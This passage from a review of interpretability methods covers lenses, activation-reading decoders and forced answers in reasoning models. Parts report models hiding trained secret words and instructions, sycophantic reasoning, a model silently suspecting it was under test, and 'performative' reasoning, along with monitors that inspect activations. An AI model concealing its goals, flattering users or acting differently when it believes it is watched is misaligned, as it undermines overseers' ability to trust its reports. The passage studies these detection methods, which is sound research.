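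Probes also detect different parts of grammar best at different depths. In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025), probes for phrases like "day to day" did best in BERT's late-middle layers and rejected scrambled versions such as "day day to" most accurately at layer 9. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) tested 13 text-generating models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The difference between finite clauses ("that she left") and bare ones ("her leave") appeared in all 13. The smaller difference between infinitival clauses ("her to leave") and bare ones was weaker and limited to fewer layers, and in three models it was absent or slightly reversed.

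Control tasks remain standard, and researchers now design them for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on two models to predict which activations from a chain of thought would help the model solve a task when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain helped more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, which suggests they had detected something besides position.

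Controls can't show that a probe's best layer matters to the model's command of grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) used probes that reconstruct the tree of grammatical links in a sentence, and for most models the best layer was in the first half of the network. The paper then tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" to "Many girls insulted herself". How well the probes reconstructed a model's trees barely predicted how well the model did on these tests. The only statistically significant relationship was for pronouns like those in the example, and only with two of the three types of probe.

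## Three ways of turning one internal state into words

A lens uses the model's own output step to turn an activation into words, so it doesn't need the hand-made labels of a trained probe. But that step normally takes the last layer's activations as input, and a researcher applying it to a middle layer must choose a replacement for the layers in between. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens use different replacements, and they can produce different words from the same activation.

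### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens puts nothing in place of the missing layers. Let *h* be the activation, let norm be the rescaling that the model applies just before its output, and let *U* be the table that turns the result into a score for each token. The logit lens ranks tokens by

softmax(*U* norm(*h*)).

In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the method by running the language model GPT-2 on the abstract of the paper on its successor, GPT-3. After "GPT-3, an", the guesses from earlier layers included "enormous" and "massive". After "model with 175", one guess was "million", where the abstract has "billion". The first layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of roughly the right kind, and the guesses often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer.

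The logit lens relies on a direction in the activation meaning the same thing at every layer. A model could scramble its coordinates at one layer, unscramble them later and produce exactly the same text. In between, the lens would return gibberish even though no information was missing. GPT-2 probably doesn't do this, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and the usual training methods favour many small changes over a few large ones. The logit lens fails entirely on some other models, such as BLOOM and OPT, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026).

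*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) adds a learned correction for each layer:

softmax(*U* norm(*Ah* + *b*)).

Training adjusts the table *A* and the list *b* until the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. On the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the tuned lens did.

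The tuned lens treats the best translation of an activation as the one that best predicts the output, but a good prediction can depend very little on the activation. Anthropic's researchers tried all three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that in the first third of the layers, *A* left the activation almost unchanged, and the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens because of *b*, which is the same for every input.

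### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens starts by measuring how an activation affects the last layer. Adding a tiny amount to one number in the activation and running the remaining layers slightly changes the numbers in the last layer, both at that position and, because attention carries information forward, at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one final number per unit of change in one of the activation's numbers.

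This table differs from text to text. Anthropic's researchers therefore averaged it over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, over every position *t* in a text, and over every position *t′* from *t* onwards:

*J* = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub>(*t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*).

Each layer has its own *J*, and the lens ranks tokens by softmax(*U* norm(*Jh*)). If *J* is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. *J* is averaged over texts because the Jacobian for a single text reflects both what a concept generally tends to make the model output and how the concept is used in that text. The average is meant to keep only the general tendency.

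*A* and *J* are both tables that stand in for the missing layers, but they give different words. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, offers an explanation. The fitted map *A* captures whatever in the last layer usually accompanies a given activation, including conclusions that the model has not yet computed at that point. The Jacobian *J* measures the effect of a change to the activation that is too small to trigger further inference.

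A lens fitted with a straight line and a lens that averages local slopes can turn the same state into different words. Suppose one number *s* in an activation is 1 in texts about spiders and 0 in other texts, and half the texts are about spiders. A later layer sets the score for "eight" to 1 if *s* is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. The straight line that best predicts this score from *s* has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of *s*, which is 0.25/0.25 = 1, so the fitted lens would turn "spider" into "eight". But a tiny change to *s* when it is 0 or 1 doesn't change the score, so the average local slope is 0 and "eight" doesn't appear in the second lens.

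Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) showed in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the two slopes are equal when activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If *s* had a Gaussian distribution with mean ½ and standard deviation ½, and the step at ½ were very steep instead of vertical, some texts would fall on the step and both slopes would be about 0.8. But Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations are far from Gaussian, because a few of their values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The tuned lens fits probabilities instead of a straight line, but it can differ from the Jacobian lens in the same way.

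### Counting to five

Anthropic's researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." The model just counted to five, but the Jacobian lens produced much more varied words.

In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. In the middle layers, some of the top words identify the task as counting, and "halfway" and "done" track the model's progress from position to position. Neither of these words occurs in the prompt or in the answer. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also rank near the top. In the last few layers all of this gives way to the next token of the count. (The words about consciousness are what one would expect after an instruction to introspect, and they are no evidence that the model is conscious.)

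The same pattern appears when the written text is unrelated to the other task. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", and applied the lens partway through "crookedly". The middle layers gave "fruit", "imagine" and "thinking", and "orange" ranked first across a range of layers. The final layers gave "edly", the rest of the word. Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking first, then 42 about 8 per cent of the model's depth later, and the answer 49 only in the final layers.

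Readouts also change from one position to the next. While Sonnet 4.5 processed a list of animals, the lens gave animal words, including some that hadn't appeared yet. After a single colour appeared, colour words replaced most of the animal words. The top word tends to stay the same across several neighbouring positions in the middle layers, but much less so in the early and final layers.

None of these changes is a disagreement between probes, because the activation that gives "21" and the one that gives "49" are different activations.

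Asking the model a question can change the activations themselves. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read the same passage after one of two questions. When asked what the next word would be, the model answered with an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top words for the passage. When the model was asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" or a related token appeared among them at three positions. The model had used the grammatical category both times, but the question changed whether the category's name was readable through the lens. This is relativity by disturbance for the readout, although the lens itself disturbed nothing.

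### All three lenses on the same activations

For one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars as an intermediate step to answer "red". The Jacobian lens gave "color" in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but before 58 per cent of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the depth onwards.

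The researchers then assembled six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken concept the model needed, and checked how highly each lens ranked that concept at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, though it beat the logit lens only modestly on two. The tuned lens came last, and it found almost none of the concepts in the two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break, presumably because it was correctly predicting that token.

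Scoring the lenses by how well they predict the model's next token reverses their ranking. By this measure, the tuned lens is the best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Agreement between lenses also depends on what one compares. Between about 38 and 58 per cent of the way through the network, the average cosine similarity between the directions that the Jacobian and logit lenses assign to the same word rises from near 0 to about 0.7 (1 would mean identical directions). The two lenses still seldom agree on the top word there, although all three lenses agree in the last few layers.

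Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, compared the Jacobian and logit lenses on models that had given in to a majority. For example, a model might first work out that the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands is Madrid, then change its answer to Rome after scripted participants all claim it is Rome. Ni and Zou took the activation just before the model gave the wrong answer and checked whether "Spain", which nobody had mentioned, was among each lens's top 100 tokens. The table gives the rate at which this happened across a chosen range of layers, minus the rate for an unrelated entity.

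| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Much of the large gap for the first three models depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 10 instead of 100, the Jacobian lens scores only 0.12 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.00 for the others. When Ni and Zou dropped the cutoff and compared the rank of the unspoken entity with that of the unrelated one, the Jacobian lens kept its advantage for the smaller Qwen model and Llama, lost it for the larger Qwen model, and did slightly worse than the logit lens for Gemma. The gap also depends on the choice of layers. For the larger Qwen model and Llama, Ni and Zou had picked layers where the Jacobian lens did better on a separate set of questions. Another selection rule would have picked layer 62 of 64 in the larger Qwen model,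 where the two lenses did about equally well. So "Spain" was often detectable with the logit lens too, but further down the list than people normally check.

Replications elsewhere have had mixed results. The outside reviewer's team reproduced several of Anthropic's results on Qwen3.6-27B, but not those on poetry and arithmetic, and thought that the weaker model or their own mistakes might explain the failures. *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, reports that the logit lens predicted the next token better at all 11 layers tested in the small version of GPT-2. That fits Anthropic's own finding. The logit lens also did better at predicting tokens up to five places further on, which is more awkward for the Jacobian lens. The post's lens used 150 texts at most, but Anthropic's researchers found that as few as ten were enough for the Jacobian lens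 to beat the others at finding unspoken concepts in Sonnet 4.5. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, but the result is still a reason not to treat a Jacobian readout as a forecast of what the model will write later.

### The J-space and the limits of its vocabulary

Multiplying *U* by *J* gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so an activation can be broken down into these directions in more than one way. Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the directions for "salt", "water" and "sea" were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (2, 1) would then be two parts salt and one part water, but also one part salt and one part sea.

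To get a manageable inventory, Anthropic's researchers look for the combination of at most *k* directions, with no negative amounts, that is closest to the activation. The J-space is the set of all points that such combinations can reach exactly. In the example, (2, 1) is in the J-space if *k* is 2. If *k* is 1, it is outside the J-space, and the nearest point inside is (1.5, 1.5), which is pure "sea". The choice of *k* therefore affects both how much of an activation counts as part of the J-space and which words describe it.

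The researchers call this choice somewhat arbitrary and usually keep *k* to 25 or below, because in the middle layers, after typically about 25 directions, adding another improves the match no more than a random direction would. Combinations of that size account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activations beyond what random directions would explain, so most of what a model represents lies outside the J-space. Suppressing the J-space nonetheless impairs some kinds of reasoning. The words in a combination also tend to differ from those in the ranked list and to be less repetitive, even though both come from the same lens and activation.

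The lens is also restricted to single tokens. "Prompt injection", the trick of hiding instructions in text that a model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put the two together. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model relates them. In Qwen, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, the outside reviewer's team found that the lens gave phrases meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" on ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse without context. The team suspects that models with mainly English vocabularies represent something similar, but a lens restricted to single tokens couldn't show it as a phrase.

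The first third of the layers may look noisy because they hold nothing that the model could put into words, or because the lens misses what they hold. Yan and colleagues give a reason to suspect the lens, which replaces the remaining layers with one fixed table. The errors this causes grow with the number of layers replaced. An experiment without the lens gives some support to the first explanation. Anthropic's researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a blend of the numbers for two countries, and varied the proportions. In early layers the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38 per cent of the depth, where readouts start to make sense, it jumped from one country to the other. This suggests that something changes in the model at that depth, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers contain nothing the model could express.

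### One fact or three questions

The logit lens shows what the model would output if it stopped at the current layer, the tuned lens predicts what it will output, and the Jacobian lens shows what it could output. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gives "red" and the Jacobian lens gives "Mars". Both are correct, because the activation makes "red" predictable and also tends to push the model towards "Mars".

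"Vah" may accurately show what the model would output if it stopped there, but people use both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens to learn which concepts the model is using. One lens can do this more accurately than another. In Anthropic's tests on questions that need an intermediate step, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the unspoken concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions for it. This is good evidence that the Jacobian lens more accurately identifies the concepts the model uses, at least those with single-token names.

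What the model *could* say is less definite than it sounds, because it depends on which effects one averages. The reviewer observes that Jacobian lenses restricted to the current position do only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests, so most of the advantage comes from counting effects on later tokens. Yan and colleagues found a more even balance in Qwen3-8B. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which a needed concept was among the top ten tokens. The standard lens averaged 18.7 such combinations, a lens using only same-position effects averaged 17.1, and one using only effects on later positions averaged 15.0. Keeping only the strongest fifth of the effects raised the average to 22.1.

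Ostrow and colleagues worked out which directions the averaging favours. For a direction *v* of length one,

length of *Jv* = *a* × *ρ*<sub>τ</sub> × *ρ*<sub>c</sub>.

Here *a* is the average size of the effect that a nudge along *v* has on the last layer, *ρ*<sub>τ</sub> measures how steady that effect is across later positions, and *ρ*<sub>c</sub> measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both *ρ* values lie between 0 and 1. *ρ*<sub>τ</sub> should be high for a document's topic and low for a word's part of speech. Ostrow and colleagues also propose a family of lenses that multiply the effect at a distance of *τ* tokens by e<sup>−iωτ</sup> before averaging. Setting ω to 0 gives the original lens, while larger values pick out effects that alternate more quickly from token to token. They demonstrated this on a toy task.

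Choosing ω is like choosing which readers count when measuring usable information, so this too is relativity of access.

The word "disposed" suggests a comparison with Dennett's absent-minded driver, who could have told a passenger something about the road. But "halfway" in the readout doesn't establish what Sonnet 4.5 would have said if someone had interrupted its count. The lens gives only an average tendency, and as Ostrow and colleagues stress, an average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian for any one text. To find out what the model would say at that moment, we have to force it to answer.

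The average tendency and the actual answer sometimes match. In another of Anthropic's experiments, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in its activations, and added the Jacobian lens's direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the prompt. The model wrote "lightning" at the point in its reply where it named the thought it had detected, not at the start.

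## Asking questions of a model's activations in plain language

A lens returns single tokens, and the reader has to work out how they fit together. Researchers can instead insert an activation into a language model's input, next to an ordinary question, and have that model reply in sentences. This is the way of reading an activation that is most like questioning a person. But the model that replies, called the decoder, runs separately from the model that produced the activation, even if the two are exact copies, and it receives only the activation and the question.

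### Copying an activation into another prompt

*Patchscopes* (2024) set out a version that needs no training. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) explain it with the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales". They ran the phrase through a 40-layer model and saved the activation at "Wales" from every layer. They then gave the model a second text, called an inspection prompt, which lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung with a short description of each and ends with the placeholder "x". They replaced the activation at "x" with one of the saved activations, and the model continued the pattern by describing whatever that activation represented. For names like this, the descriptions usually matched the right person or place before layer 20.

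The output depends on the wording of the inspection prompt. If the activation for "Spain" replaces the one for "x", a prompt about the largest city in x should produce "Madrid", and a prompt about the currency of x should produce "euro". Hussein and colleagues compared this method with trained probes on eight tasks. The prompting method did better in the early layers on seven tasks, while the probes did better in some later layers on four. The scoring was generous to the prompting method, because they inserted each activation at many layers and counted a success if any insertion produced the right answer.

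The activation may also not have encoded "Madrid" at all. The model's remaining layers still run after the insertion and can supply facts about geography, so an activation that encoded only "Spain" would be enough to produce "Madrid". A linear probe has only its labelled examples to draw on, which may explain part of the difference in the early layers. In terms of usable information, the activation makes "Madrid" available to any reader that already encodes which city is the largest in Spain, but this doesn't show that the model had retrieved "Madrid" when it processed "Spain".

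Wording can even determine whether a decoder recovers any information from an activation. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes inserting a document's averaged activations into prompts for a small Qwen model. The model output that the document was empty when prompted to state its topic in one sentence, but when the prompt was the opening of a scientific abstract, the continuation contained some information about the topic. So a decoder's report that an activation contains nothing is poor evidence that the activation is empty.

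### Training a model to answer

An untrained decoder has never been given an activation from a middle layer in place of a word. LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the decoder to read such activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some attribute, along with a question about that attribute and the answer. The prompt might tell the target model to talk like a pirate, and the question might be about the assistant's tone. The researchers save the target model's activations and fine-tune the decoder to produce the answer from the activations and the question.

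In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders on a wider range of tasks. They kept the LatentQA questions and added yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. They also had the decoder predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. The training data totaled about a million examples. They call these decoders activation oracles.

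The oracle's prompt contains placeholders followed by a question. If *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder, early in its run, and *v* is the activation under study, the oracle continues with

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The formula gives *v* the same length as *h* before adding it, so the oracle can take activations from layers where they differ greatly in size.

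In one example, Karvonen and colleagues used a model fine-tuned to play Taboo, in which it must get the user to guess a secret word without saying it. They ran the model on a prompt and took its activation at the token where its reply begins. The oracle answered one question about this activation with the model's goal and another with the secret word, "tree". Both answers are correct, though the oracle drew different content from the same internal state.

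Asking for the secret word also presupposes that the model has one. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and they report that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. An oracle asked for the secret word of an ordinary model, which has none, might well name one.

Across 20 Taboo models, each with a different word, the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. Another model followed encoded instructions that it was trained never to reveal. The oracle identified these 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of that kind. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions by hand for each test and used whichever did better on a separate set of prompts, so the scores are for well-chosen wording.

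### The activation or the decoder's own knowledge

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether decoders need the activations. It used a standard set of factual questions, such as what the currency is in a country mentioned in a text. One version of Llama 3.1 received the target model's activations and the question, and another received only the text and the question. The LatentQA decoder averaged 0.64 and Patchscopes 0.38, but the model given only the text and the question also averaged 0.64. With a Ministral model, the text-only version scored higher than either decoder.

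They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction matched the LatentQA decoder on most of the tasks. A decoder could therefore do well on these questions by recovering the text and answering from general knowledge, which would reveal nothing about how the target model had processed the text.

To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues invented people with invented countries, foods and games, and fine-tuned models on their biographies. They could then choose whether the target model, the decoder or both had learned about these people. The table gives average accuracy over six attributes.

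| Which model had learned the facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Target model only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Decoder only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The decoders did equally well whether the target model had learned the facts or never encountered them. In the latter case, some answers were probably guesses, because the decoders had learned at most ten possible answers for each attribute. But even the guesses must have come from the decoders, since the target model had never seen the invented words.

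The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret, because a decoder that has never seen the name of an invented food may be unable to produce it even if the activation encodes it. Another of their tests avoids this problem by using real foods, countries and sports. The target model learned facts about people that did not fit the associations of their names, and the decoders' answers still matched those associations more often than they matched what the target model had learned.

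Activation oracles do somewhat better on a test of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues taught models shuffled facts about 100 fictional people and gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name. An untrained decoder answered correctly about 5 per cent of the time. The oracles answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time for three open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Most answers were therefore wrong, but shuffling prevents the oracle from guessing the facts from the names, so some of the information must have come from the activations. The target models' own knowledge was also fragile, as they answered over 80 per cent of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

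Other researchers found the oracles difficult to use on new tasks. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently invented details when pressed for specifics. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of this to the LatentQA questions. Many of these questions ask for information that is hard to retrieve from the activations, which may teach the decoder to guess.

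Bauer and colleagues generated their own training questions by having a language model split a chain of thought in two and ask about the second part. The answer had to be hard to infer from the words of the first part but plausibly present in its activations. With this and other changes, such as reading five layers instead of one, the oracles' score on the team's tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They say the improved oracles still often make things up.

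Bauer and colleagues also found that an oracle can have information that its yes-or-no answers don't show. One test asked whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, meaning that it told the user what they wanted to hear. The original oracle was right 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, because it tended to answer "No" whatever the question. But the oracle also assigns a score to each answer, and when they ranked the cases by the difference between the "Yes" and "No" scores, a sycophantic case ranked above a non-sycophantic one about 83 per cent of the time.

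### Descriptions without a question

A researcher who doesn't ask a specific question can't suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Anthropic's work on translating activations into text, trained two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbalizer, gets an activation *h* and a fixed instruction to describe it, and writes a description *z*. The other, the reconstructor, gets only *z* and tries to recover *h*. Training makes the average of

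‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

as small as possible, where *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. Nobody has to know the right description in advance. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require *z* to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text that still allowed good reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore started by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had told to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. With this method, the researcher doesn't ask a question, but the descriptions may still reflect Opus's ideas about how models think.

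Anthropic used the method to investigate why an early version of Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They doubt they would have thought to ask an oracle about Russian. If they had asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle's "yes" might have been only a plausible guess.

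The descriptions also contained signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the researchers found such signs in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Only two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work showed the signs, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. When the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, the signs became less common or stayed about the same. Nobody can check directly what the model believed, but the descriptions changed in the direction one would expect if they reflected its beliefs.

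Many claims in the descriptions are wrong, and further training barely changed the share of false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the text doesn't mention. Claims were more often right if they were about the general theme rather than details, or if they recurred at several neighbouring positions rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to verify single claims.

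Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then trained some of their verbalizers to answer questions. Simple rewording of the questions raised or lowered scores by about 10 per cent. One such change replaced "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question about whether the assistant had acted out of ethical concern. When they asked one of these verbalizers about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, the verbalizer gave a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

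### When the decoder has made the content up

A decoder works on a copy of the target model's activation, so questions to the decoder don't change the original. An invented answer is therefore not a case of relativity by disturbance, at least for the target model. The question helps produce the answer, but the answer is wrong about the activation. For Dennett, a person's sincere report does much to settle what that person experienced, but a decoder's report lacks this authority because it describes another model's state.

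Two different answers about one activation show relativity of access if both come from the activation. One way to check this is to keep the question fixed and change the activation. The Taboo test does this with 20 models, each with a different secret word. A decoder that ignored the activations and always gave the same word would be right for at most one model, or 5 per cent of the time if each model counted equally. The oracle was right 21 per cent of the time, and the words never appeared in the prompts, so at least some of its correct answers came from the activations.

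This check doesn't settle the case of Madrid. If someone swapped "Spain" for "Japan", the answer would change to "Tokyo" whether the target model had retrieved the city or the decoder had supplied it, because the activation provides the country either way. A decoder that could name cities but had no information about which countries they were in would separate the two possibilities. Li and colleagues' test with unexpected facts about people comes close to this, and their decoders did badly on it.

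An easier check is to repeat the question. On a Taboo test, Bauer and colleagues found that 46.6 per cent of an oracle's answers were right. When they sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3 per cent were right, but fewer than a fifth of the cases remained. This method filters out guesses that vary between attempts, but it wouldn't filter out an answer that the decoder's own associations produce every time, such as a typical favourite food for someone with a Spanish name.

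Reliability matters more as models write out less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. If such a monitor is built on a decoder, people can investigate false alarms caused by invented content. But if the decoder outputs "No" by default, as Bauer and colleagues' did, they may not think to look further.

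## When a reasoning model has settled on its answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers, which raises the question of where in the text it settled on the answer. Dennett's question about when a content becomes conscious has the same form. In both cases, many events in the system have definite times, but it is hard to say which of them, if any, is the settling or the becoming conscious. With a model, researchers can at least force an answer after every sentence of the reasoning.

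### Three dates for one answer

Boppana and colleagues tried to find when two large reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, settled on their answers. They used trained probes, forced answers and a second language model reading the text to predict the option that the reasoning model would finally choose, whether or not it was correct. They told the second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" until the text leaned towards an option.

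The questions came from two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice well from the start, and the reader reached similar accuracy only later. On a question about the term "New World Order", R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them stayed above 90 per cent. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA, all three methods were much less accurate at the start and improved gradually.

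To measure this, they compared how fast the methods improve. They fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the course of the reasoning, took the difference between two curves' slopes at every 5 per cent of the reasoning's length, and averaged the absolute differences. If the reader's accuracy climbs steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 and the probe's from 0.7 to 0.9, the slopes are 0.6 and 0.2, and the measure is 0.4.

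| Model and test | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between the tests is large for R1 and much smaller for gpt-oss-120b. The measure also ignores a constant lead. A probe that stayed 30 points ahead of the reader throughout would score zero, so a score near zero means that the text and the activations gain information at the same rate, though one may still reveal the answer earlier. The reader's date also depends on its instructions, because "N/A" never matches the model's choice and a reader that guessed more often would have scored higher early on.

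The kind of probe affects when a model seems to have settled on its answer, just as it affects what grammar BERT seems to contain. On R1's MMLU answers, a linear probe that read one activation at a time averaged 31.9 per cent, hardly better than the 28.2 per cent of a control trained on random labels. Boppana and colleagues got 88.0 per cent with an attention probe, which reads the activations at every position so far, gives each a learned weight and classifies the weighted combination.

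The attention probe's success also makes it harder to tell from its results when the model settled on its answer. Activations at earlier positions never change, so if the answer was readable at the end of the question, the probe can still read it there halfway through the reasoning, whatever the model is computing by then.

The answer can still change after the probe reaches high confidence. On a question about Python programming, the probe reached 90 per cent for an option that would have been right in Python 2. At the 38th step R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and the text and the probe both moved to another option. In R1's MMLU reasoning, Boppana and colleagues found that written changes of course were less than half as common, per step, when the probe stayed above 90 per cent throughout. They also looked for a regular order between these changes and jumps in the probe, but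 whether the words tended to come before or after the jumps varied with the model, the test and the length of the window they searched.

### What a forced answer measures

Researchers force an answer by inserting the marker that normally ends the reasoning, sometimes in the middle of a calculation. A model rarely ends its own reasoning there, so it must answer from an unusual context.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that accuracy depended heavily on when a model had to answer. Dalton gave 100 addition problems to two versions of Olmo 3, a small open model, from different stages of its training. When the models had to give the sum at once, they got 99 and 98 per cent right. When Dalton cut off their written working two-thirds of the way through and made them give the sum, they got 19 and 17 per cent. With all the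 working in place, they got 89 and 95 per cent.

The models probably hadn't lost the sums and then found them again. Dalton points out that unfinished working may contain a partial result, such as the total for one column, which makes the model more likely to output something similar even if the information needed for the full sum is still in its activations. This is relativity by disturbance, because the demand for an answer and the unfinished text together help produce the wrong answer, though the disturbance affects only a copy. Boppana and colleagues saw a similar effect in two mid-sized models trained to imitate R1, whose forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. They suggest the models may have relied too heavily on whatever they were computing at the time.

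Even when a model is forced to answer after every sentence, researchers have to choose which answer marks the point where it settled. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first correct answer and counts every later step as performative. Dalton requires the answer to be correct at that point and at every later one. Under Dalton's rule, at most 18.8 per cent of the answers to four-digit and six-digit sums in any condition had settled by halfway through the working, and at most 44.4 per cent by four-fifths of the way. The rule in *Drop the Act* would place many of the same answers close to the start, since the models could often give the sum before writing anything.

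Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, instead looked for the last time a model changed its answer, whether or not the answer was right. They report that the forced answers of Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed in only 32 per cent of queries, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a forecasting model's forced answer without any reasoning matched its usual answer on 67 per cent of questions.

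On multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues also found about three brief flips per chain of thought, in which the answer changed and soon changed back. They treat these flips as noise and filter them out by accepting a new answer only after it has lasted several sentences. Suppose the forced answers after successive sentences are C, B, C, C, D, D, D. Without the filter, the answer changes three times and settles at the fifth sentence. If an answer must last two sentences to count, it changes once and settles at the sixth. The filter is reasonable for deciding when to stop the model to save computing time, but using it means assuming that an answer lasting one sentence was never really the model's answer.

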